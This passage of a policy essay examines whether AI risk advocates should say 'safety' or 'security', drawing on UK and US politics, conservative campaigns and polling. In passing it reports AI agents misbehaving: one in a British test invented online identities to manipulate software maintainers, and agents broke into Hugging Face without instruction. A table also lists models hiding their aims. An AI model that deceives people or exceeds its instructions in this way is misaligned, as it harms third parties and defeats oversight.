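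This objection to the word "security" has been answered better than any other. Security services already guard against disloyal insiders, and they could treat a model with access to a company's computers in much the same way. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle accepted in a letter to Parliament that dangers might come from the models themselves. The renamed institute later launched an international research project on AI behaviour and control with Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic (UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

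Events made it easier for officials to think of an AI system as an intruder. In one British test, an agent researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve its code. The attempt failed, and ordinary customers would not have met this behaviour, because the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model could do. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, Britain was considering compulsory tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

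But a security office could recognise these agents because they behaved like burglars and con men. Loss of control might also happen quietly. The Center for AI Policy expected people to delegate more and more decisions to AI systems. If a government did this until nobody could correct the systems or manage without them, there would be no break-in, and it isn't clear what a security office would investigate.

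### Nine harms under two labels

The table below shows whether each label covers various cases. "Plainly" means that hardly anyone who uses the label would dispute that it covers the case, and "arguably" means that its users disagree. "AI security" here means protecting AI systems from attack or protecting a country from threats. When advocates use it only as a substitute for "AI safety", it covers whatever they meant by "AI safety".

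| Harm | AI safety | AI security | The deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women's CVs | Arguably | Not at all | Nobody is attacking, and some safety researchers leave bias to AI ethics |
| A medical system misses a disease | Plainly | Not at all | The fault is of no use to an attacker |
| A tax office's system accuses innocent families | Arguably | Not at all | The data is wrong, but nobody tampered with it |
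| A chatbot encourages a child to self-harm | Plainly | Arguably | Kyle's list includes crimes against children, but here no criminal is using the system |
| A user gets help growing a pathogen | Plainly | Plainly | The user is the attacker |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Arguably | Plainly | Other safeguards fail once a thief has the model |
| An agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into a company | Plainly | Arguably | The victim has suffered an attack, but the developer has no outside enemy |
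| A model hides its aims from its developers | Plainly | Arguably | Officials must accept that the model could be an adversary |
| AI removes most of the jobs in an industry | Arguably | Not at all | Britain counted this as a safety matter in 2023, but many researchers do not |

The word "security" covers everything an advocate does if they work only on pathogens and stolen model weights. An advocate who works on deceptive models can use the word too, but will have to explain each time why a model counts as an adversary. The word does not cover work on hiring tools or medical errors. This may be why the loudest early objections in Britain came from organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact, which were mainly concerned with AI in everyday use.

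### What engineers meant by "safety"

The critics discussed so far want to keep "safety" because it is broad. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think the AI safety field had emptied the word of its meaning before any government dropped it. They call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

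Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project, later helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. He proposed that a society first decide how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, then set a threshold above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, he recommended that any one person's risk of death never exceed 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) a year, about the level of the routine risks people normally accept, and that designers aim for 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸). Experts could calculate these risks, but in a democracy Starr wanted elected representatives and regulators to decide which were acceptable.

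Engineers then turn the threshold into a requirement for particular equipment. One common scale, the safety integrity level, uses the probability *p* that a protective system will fail when it is needed. The system reduces the risk by a factor of 1/*p*. The range for *p* is between one in ten and one in 100 at level 1, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at level 4, the strictest. Finally, the maker writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its threshold in a particular setting, and a regulator can approve or reject the case.

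Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its numerical targets. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, derives a target from a safety case, whereas engineers use a safety case to show that a system has met a target set by someone else. Other company documents describe plans to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation would detect and stop it, but AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful answers. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general, whereas AI laboratories infer models' fitness for war from tests of general ability.

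On this account, Vance could mock "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris only because AI researchers had attached the word to hypothetical machines. In the next sentence he called for "reliable power plants", and power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering. This is a good point about his choice of words, but the rest of his speech suggests he was thinking more about European regulation and censorship than about alignment research.

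Khlaaf and Myers West do not think "security" would be an improvement. They argue that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards makes both worse, because failures in one can cause failures in the other. If an army builds a commercial model into a targeting system, an attacker who tampered with the model's training data might cause the army to strike the wrong building. Commenting on the British renaming in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf welcomed the chance that the institute would investigate such weaknesses. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear defence systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators who had no partnerships with the industry.

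Their argument is strongest for systems with a specific task. A hospital can count how many tumours its software misses per thousand scans, and a regulator can set a limit. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things. Nobody has accident statistics for engineered pandemics or escaped agents, so a threshold of one in 10,000 would be a guess. Khlaaf and Myers West largely avoid this difficulty by treating such dangers as speculative, a view that became harder to hold after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. They also portray "AI safety" organisations as promoters of rapid military adoption. That describes some of them, but hardly ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

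Their argument about who decides is stronger. Without an agreed threshold, a company that judges its own model acceptably safe has decided alone how much danger other people must live with, whether the field is called "safety" or "security."

Khlaaf and Myers West's definition would also change the table. A faulty medical system would be a central case of safety, while help with a pathogen and the theft of a model would fall outside it, because they do not count misuse as a safety hazard in the engineering sense. Birtwistle wanted the British institute to keep a broad idea of safety, and Khlaaf and Myers West want a strict one, so a government that restored the word "safety" would still have to choose between the two definitions. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute listed who decides what "safe AI" means as one of five tests for a British AI bill (MLex's *UK AI bill must address who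 defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025)). The human rights committee called for such a bill in September 2026, and the government let the deadline for a reply pass without making commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

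## The alternative of using neither word

Most people who argue over "safety" and "security" are thinking about how to talk to officials. Other advocates want to reach ordinary conservatives and doubt that either word will do so. They talk instead about children, work, faith, human dignity and the power of large technology companies.

Their reasoning starts from a split on the American right. Foreign-policy conservatives want the United States to beat China and generally trust the agencies that would help it do so, which makes them a natural audience for "AI security". Populists blame technology companies for silencing Trump and his supporters online, and many of them also distrust the security agencies. In *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, Glasspool Malone and Malone compare the case for controlling AI to the "One Percent Doctrine" of Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president,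 which held that the government should treat even a one-percent chance of catastrophe as a certainty. They connect the doctrine with the CIA's use of waterboarding. They were criticizing talk of extinction, but a plan to put intelligence agencies in charge of AI would be unlikely to reassure them.

The AI industry also uses security arguments, usually against regulation. An industry-funded group ran an advertisement for a Texas Republican that never mentioned AI and was only about American technology and the race to beat China, according to Hadas Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). A related group offered influencers $5,000 a video to present China's technological rise as a threat (Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*). An advocate who warns populists about China may sound like the companies that populists already dislike.

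### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. The conservative policy writer Brad Littlejohn recalls in *Fighting for a Better Future* that supporters wanted one national standard and warned that China might otherwise win. They were using national security to argue for fewer rules.

The Republicans who fought the ban talked about protecting their citizens, especially children, and about states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI, and the ban would have undone it. "We don't beta-test on our kids," she told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it, and called it a violation of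 states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote a letter that 16 other governors signed. They endorsed "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' power to protect their citizens.

Ted Cruz tried to rescue the ban by negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn. Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. She then joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1.

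In a Republican Senate, appeals on behalf of children and resentment of "tech bros", as Bannon called them, prevailed over an argument about China. But the senators only had to leave the states alone. Many voted for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the vote created no rule for advanced models.

### A speech to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, went much further that September. He told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff.

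Miller discussed extinction first but briefly, because he had found many people strangely unconcerned by it. He spent most of the talk on what would happen if the technology worked as its makers hoped. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco. Husbands would stop being breadwinners, and families would live on government payments. People would prefer AI companions to spouses, and engineers would worship the machine they had built. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate.

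He wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and a campaign to shame anyone who worked on it. He also rejected the idea of a race with China, saying that the two countries were running towards the same cliff. The usual security pitch, by contrast, is that America has to stay ahead.

Miller thought the talk had gone well, judging by the questions and the interest from conservative media. When he posted the text online, some readers who shared his fear of AI were unhappy with it. One warned that if conservatives describe AI as a liberal plot, liberals may decide to support it. The reader also thought parts of the talk were untrue, since most large AI companies did not seem to want chatbots to replace their users' closest relationships, and several had trained their models to refuse sexual role-play. The reader suggested saying that even liberals now worried about people's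 attachments to chatbots, which would have kept Miller's concern for marriage without insulting anyone.

Miller replied that he was choosing arguments to suit his audience, and that he would talk to liberals about economic inequality. This answers the complaint about emphasis but not the one about blame, because a liberal can read the conservative version online and see who he blames in it.

### The Alliance for a Better Future

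Some of the conservatives who had fought the ban on state AI laws kept in touch through a group chat. According to Littlejohn, they met in September 2025 and agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passed strong protections for families, workers and communities.

The chat grew into the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched publicly in March 2026. Its members included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. In its launch video, the group asked whether people would control AI or AI would control them, putting the question of loss of control in plain words.

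The Alliance wants to protect families from manipulative products, protect workers and creators from having to train their own replacements, and keep American AI democratic and constitutional. The third goal includes guarding "digital borders" against foreign adversaries and stopping billionaires from endangering national security for profit. So the Alliance does use security language, but applies it to American companies as well as foreign states.

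The same month, the Institute for Family Studies also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and ControlAI. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

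### Humans First

By May 2025, Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered AI for Bannon's programme War Room, was summing up his views as "Humans First". He objected to AI on religious grounds and told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors". He never expected AI to destroy humanity. But according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the fullest account of what followed, he thought the warnings of people who expected this could support a mass movement, even if they were exaggerated.

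That summer Allen began discussing such a movement with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organisation that became Humans First, and the Center lent it money to start. The Center's staff looked for someone to lead the new organisation's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who had helped arrange the Trump rally before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol but took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left half.

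The group presented itself as nonpartisan, but it sent different people to different places. In Florida, Kremer led a delegation to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which would require parental permission for children to use companion chatbots. In New York, three organisers with left-wing backgrounds addressed an audience that included supporters of the city's socialist mayor, while Allen sat in a back corner. When Spitfire News asked about funding, an organiser said the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group.

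In March, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* had already called Humans First a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to get around conservatives' distrust of them. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advises Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the story and called Humans First "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views, by The Dossier's count, and Elon Musk called the findings "troubling".

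Allen told NBC News, in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him. The Center for AI Safety answered that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", although a foundation rooted in effective altruism had given it more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Transformer discloses that this foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. In their replies, neither Allen nor the center disputed who had set up the group.

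In April, Humans First announced that it would become a conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, and that its progressives would leave to form their own. Kremer said that the left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working, and that activists need to trust the people beside them. In Transformer's view, the criticism had also played a significant part. Allen, who wanted a movement outside both parties, left. Schachtel thought the split proved him right, because he believed the same donors now had two organisations.

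### The report in May and Kremer's answer

On 18 May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) brought the story to a wider conservative readership. It traced Humans First to the Center for AI Safety and to money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving. It raised the possibility that Kremer was "the witting or unwitting conservative face" of somebody else's campaign. It quoted the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, which accused effective altruists of hiring enough Republicans to look bipartisan while their staff, donors and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

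Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center in several years, and that the group was already independent when she joined. "I'm not for sale," she said. She got involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults take their own lives, and she saw no conflict between those worries and supporting Trump.

Her answer is convincing about her own motives but less convincing about the group. Kremer later told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the Center's loan, and she would not disclose its size. The Center had also chosen her for her appeal to conservatives, which is close to what Schachtel alleged. There is much less evidence for his further claim that the group was a disguise for a progressive censorship agenda. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone told Kremer or Allen what to say,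 and Allen had been attacking AI on Bannon's programme before the Center met him.

The day the report came out, Humans First released a letter from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asking the president to require government review of the most powerful models before release. The letter promised "American strength, American security" and condemned "unelected elites" who experiment on the public (Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*). In June the administration set up pre-release testing, but the testing was voluntary and followed the alarm over Mythos, so the letter's influence is hard to judge.

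The attacks continued through the summer. In June a researcher at a conservative watchdog found that Humans First raised money through a progressive fundraising platform. In July the group held a day of protest against data centres, and Fox News Digital reported that an Illinois Green Party chapter had organised one of the events. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeated this as evidence that the group's conservatism was "a lie".

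Some on the left were suspicious too. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise a protest in New Jersey, received emails from progressives who feared that Humans First supported white nationalism. On the day of the protest, a journalist told her about Kremer's link to 6 January. It didn't bother her, because she had come to oppose a data centre. Few of the 30 or so protesters knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

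The exposure seems to have mattered mainly to people who follow politics for a living. Transformer found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, but the president listened to some of the critics. Anton Leicht had warned that one group's concealed origins could discredit others, and opponents did use the same attack elsewhere. In October, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced an open letter by AI company employees to effective altruist organisations through the letter's organisers' old jobs, donations and forum accounts.

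If Humans First had stated plainly in its launch materials who founded it, who lent it money and why the founders wanted a conservative partner, Sacks would still have attacked it, but he would have had nothing to reveal.

The Center for AI Safety also had ties to Irreplaceable, a campaign that appeared in late August to organise student walkouts and included veterans of the climate movement. Jeremy Ornstein, formerly a strategist for Humans First, was now a strategist for Irreplaceable while also working for the Center, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile account. Irreplaceable's website named no donors.

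### Parents and generals

| | Security | Family, work and dignity |
|---|---|---|
| Likely audience | Defence officials, foreign-policy conservatives | Parents, churches, workers, people who live near data centres |
| Usual culprit | Foreign states and criminals | AI companies and their owners |
| Policies it supports most easily | Export controls, protection of model weights, tests for hacking and weapons | Age limits for chatbots, state laws, protections for workers, limits on data centres |
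| Dangers it tends to leave out | Lost jobs, children's attachment to chatbots, bias | Stolen models, engineered pathogens, models that deceive their developers |

Both approaches can justify testing before release, which the May letter supported, but for different reasons. An official wants to know what an enemy could do with a model, while a populist wants to stop a company from experimenting on the public and so has more reason to insist that testing be mandatory.

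The family approach has a much larger audience, including many people who are not conservative. A candidate for Congress in rural Virginia wrote in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* that voters raised AI at every event in the first week of the campaign. Parents asked about addiction and self-harm, and several pastors suggested the devil was at work. A 73-year-old watermelon grower brought up extinction unprompted, asking, "But what about these rogue bots?"

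But laws that address these worries may do little about the most dangerous models. Requiring a parent's permission for a companion chatbot won't stop a laboratory from training a model that can design a pathogen, and a town that blocks a data centre may only push it into the next county. Protecting children can also conflict with other populist concerns. Nearly everyone at the New York meeting feared mass surveillance, yet the Florida bill would probably require users to prove their age, which may mean giving identity documents to a private company.

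Appealing to dignity does not commit anyone to restricting AI. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute promises to uphold "human dignity" in its *America First AI Agenda* (2025), which also calls for America to lead the world in developing and adopting AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* expresses doubt that arguments about dignity and authenticity move many voters, and argues that American politics is better described as a conflict between populists and institutions. If so, distrust of the companies may account for most of this approach's effect. Controlled tests are needed to measure how much the messages themselves persuade anyone.

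Humans First had itself moved towards security by October 2026, when it published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Ashley Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026). Export controls are a standard national security measure, but visa restrictions come from the populists' own programme, and few AI safety researchers had asked for them.

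### The midterms

Groups seeking AI rules also prepared separate messages for the two parties' voters in the 2026 elections. Public First Action, a nonprofit that had raised $80 million, was tied to the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). In July it announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who backed AI guardrails, including Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The link between the committees was public, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the network for passing them at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors while demanding transparency from AI companies.

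The industry spent more than it had hoped, and its super PACs "struggled to turn spending into victories", according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

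The results were less encouraging for anyone trying to change the Republican Party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In the same exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but that the cost of living and Trump himself decided the election as a whole. A Republican politician could conclude that ignoring voters' worries about AI had done the party little harm, or that it had lost the party three governorships.

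At a party conference in Denver, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced research into how to talk to voters about AI before 2028. Co-founder Rob Flaherty said that voters hadn't known which party to trust at the start of the campaign and that Democrats now had the lead (Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). DeSantis and some other Republicans had distanced themselves from Trump's support for the industry. If Democrats make AI regulation a party cause, these Republicans will have to defend it to conservatives as something other than a Democratic idea, whatever words they choose.

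## Does the wording change what people support?

Advocates who say "AI security" to conservatives assume that "safety" puts this audience off and that "security" can win it back. The first assumption looks wrong for Republican voters, since large majorities of them support AI safety rules even when pollsters use the word "safety". It is still unclear whether "security" would win more support, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only that word.

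The dispute over the word has had little visible effect on the public's general mood about AI. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, as ChatGPT spread. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, through Cruz's campaign against the AI Safety Institute, Vance's speech in Paris and the institute's change of name. But the total could stay steady even if Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, so results by party matter more.

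### Republicans and safety rules

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological lead. Because the question contained both "safety" and "security", we can't tell which word attracted people, but "safety" evidently didn't drive many Republicans away.

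The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules, asked a much longer list of questions in June 2026. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels of volunteers and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents chose required safety and security standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and that 77% of Republicans chose the standards. Among both Republicans and Democrats, 72% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release.

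The institute asked whether the government should focus more on "AI opportunity" or on "AI safety review", a choice close to the contrast Vance had drawn in Paris. Republicans chose the safety review by 62% to 23%, according to the full questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The description of the review mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so security concerns may have increased support for the option labeled "safety".

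Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 750 Republican voters in May 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), respondents chose between the positions of two men who had served Trump. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had promised to "make sure that things stay safe", and 71% sided with him. Another 12% sided with David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who wanted to "let the private sector cook". ARI picked the quotations, and some respondents may have preferred a serving Treasury secretary, but Republicans didn't hear "safe" as a Democratic word when Bessent used it.

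Most of these questions use "safety" in its everyday sense, in phrases like "safety tests" and "safety review". A Republican can want safety tests for AI, as for cars and medicines, and still distrust people who call themselves AI safety advocates. The polls are much weaker evidence of how people react to "AI safety" as the name of a movement, which is what Cruz attacked.

### Where the party gaps come from

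The best polling evidence that conservatives are especially interested in security comes from the AI Policy Institute, which found Republicans more supportive than Democrats on several security questions. The widest of these gaps was 11 points, on export controls. The institute reports gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions, usually with Democrats more supportive, though Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose a safety review over AI opportunity.

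| What respondents supported or preferred | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 65% | 71% |
| Export controls on AI hardware and software | 61% | 72% |
| Keeping AI from America's enemies, over freedom to innovate | 77% | 74% |
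| Government-led safety standards, over company-led ones | 67% | 61% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 49% |

Republicans do not support the security proposals noticeably more than they support safety tests. The partisan gap on national security tests opened because fewer Democrats supported them (56%) than supported a formal safety review (64%), while Republican support for the two was almost the same. The question began with a statement that the federal government was already working with AI companies on such tests, and 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of Trump's performance as president, so they may have been thinking about who would run the tests.

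Some of these gaps could also be due to chance. The sample contained 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). With groups of that size, and after allowing for weighting based on the institute's margin of error, a gap has to reach nine or ten points before it is unlikely to be chance. The gap on export controls is larger than that, and the one on national security tests is borderline. The gaps of two to six points could easily reflect no real difference.

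Republicans are more clearly reluctant about international cooperation. A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Independents were evenly divided (Fox News, 2026). If Republicans are cool towards "shared safety standards", they may object more to the word "shared" than to "safety".

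### The closest comparison between the words

ARI and the AI Policy Institute asked Republicans about similar policies a month apart. In ARI's poll, 71% said the law should require "independent security testing" of the most advanced systems, and in the institute's poll, 72% supported a bill for safety tests. The two words therefore look interchangeable.

But the institute also asked people to choose between voluntary review and a required "government safety review", and only 62% of Republicans chose the required one, nine points fewer than with the "security" wording. The two questions also differ over who does the testing. In Gallup's survey, 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests and 48% wanted the government to do it. That difference is more than large enough to explain the nine points, even if the wording had no effect.

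Trump's name might matter more than the choice between "safety" and "security." When ARI told Republicans that Trump was considering government tests for national security risks, 77% of them supported the plan. The AI Policy Institute described similar tests without mentioning Trump and found 65% support. However, the institute also told respondents that critics feared too much government influence over private companies, while ARI gave no argument against the plan.

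### Subjects and events

Message tests show that people find some topics much more compelling than others, which may be more useful for an advocate to know than a small difference between labels. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six topics: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

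Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in between, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a security subject especially appeals to the right. But it is evidence about the danger, not the name of the field, since an advocate can talk about biological weapons under the name "AI safety", as the British government did in 2023.

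The method only ranks messages, so one can beat 17 others without changing anyone's mind about a policy, and the one that comes last may still have some effect. Trippenbach and two of the other three authors work for a campaign agency or for organisations that want more public attention to AI risk, and they were arguing for a move away from talking about extinction before they presented the test. Still, existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most groups, and its highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

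That seems hard to reconcile with the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% of Republicans agreed there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. But people can agree with a statement without giving anything up, and many tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues made them choose between worries.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, they heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

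For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" because people who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now had a real case to consider. Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation, and they were more receptive to particular measures, such as a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis, than to "more regulation" in general. Engagious describes the argument as a case for "safety guardrails" and says it works with men and women of both ideologies.

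If this is right, advocates can persuade conservatives of the case for AI safety by telling them about the incident, and have less need to change the name. But the evidence is thin. The published summary doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part, and people in a focus group are not a random sample of conservatives. The August script also differed from July's in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of saying it makes people "dumber". Engagious is probably right that the incident mattered most, but this evidence isn't enough to prove it.

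Researchers can better separate a message from its messenger by withholding the speaker's name. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the conservative Institute for Family Studies showed voters, in random order, unattributed statements by prominent people with strong views on AI. A similar test of the July script, with and without the executives' names, would show whether conservatives had rejected the warning or the billionaires.

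### Security arguments for fewer rules

An advocate who brings up national security also reminds people of competition with China, which opponents of regulation use as an argument against it. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit the rapid development of AI, including 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. But it said that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions".

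Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, though more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the firm, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so they evidently don't see regulating AI and staying ahead of China as opposites.

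In Engagious' groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their support seems to conflict with the Fox News result, and it suggests that Republicans' views on cooperation depend on whether the question makes clear that China would be bound too.

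Many voters had no settled view of AI as a security problem when the American institute changed its name. In a July 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters, 41% said AI posed a serious threat to national security, 23% said it did not and 36% were unsure (Napolitan News Service, 2025). In a June 2026 poll of 1,023 likely voters, about two-thirds ranked keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries above faster innovation (AI Policy Institute, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). The questions differ too much to show a trend, and respondents to the second poll could care about adversaries without deciding how serious the threat was.

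### How much the question matters

The AI Policy Institute reports support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. Required standards had the most support and national security tests the least. Because these are different policies, the 19-point gap isn't clear evidence that the word "security" lowers support.

The two questions are very different. In the one that drew 78%, people chose between required standards and no additional regulation of AI developers. In the one that drew 59%, people read what supporters and critics thought of a single testing programme, then supported or opposed it. Both questions also contain the words "safety" and "security". The standards consisted of "safety measures and security standards", and the question about national security risks ended with a reference to "government safety testing".

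The institute writes that it tested several topics in split samples, where different people see different versions of a question. But the published questionnaire doesn't give separate sample sizes for the eight versions, and no two versions differ only in whether they say "safety" or "security". If the same people answered all eight, they had read "safety" many times before they finished.

The alternatives in a survey question can change people's answers much more than any label is likely to. When the institute asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, 63% chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over required guardrails.

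Safe to Say, a messaging service for people who work on AI governance, tells clients to avoid the label "AI safety" because the term is becoming partisan. To show how much a single word can matter, it cites an unnamed study of 60,000 people in which "standards" won 9 to 20 points more support than "ban". This overlooks the fact that a ban and a standard are different policies, and a person can sensibly want one without the other. The service also tests its recommendations on simulated audiences, which may reproduce whatever their designers already believe about Republicans.

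Two university surveys show how much party gaps depend on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported the requirement, although most people also found the argument about government overreach convincing. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record at a time when Republicans held the White House, while Maryland asked about a particular rule. Neither result suggests that Republicans would need the word "security" to accept a specific requirement.

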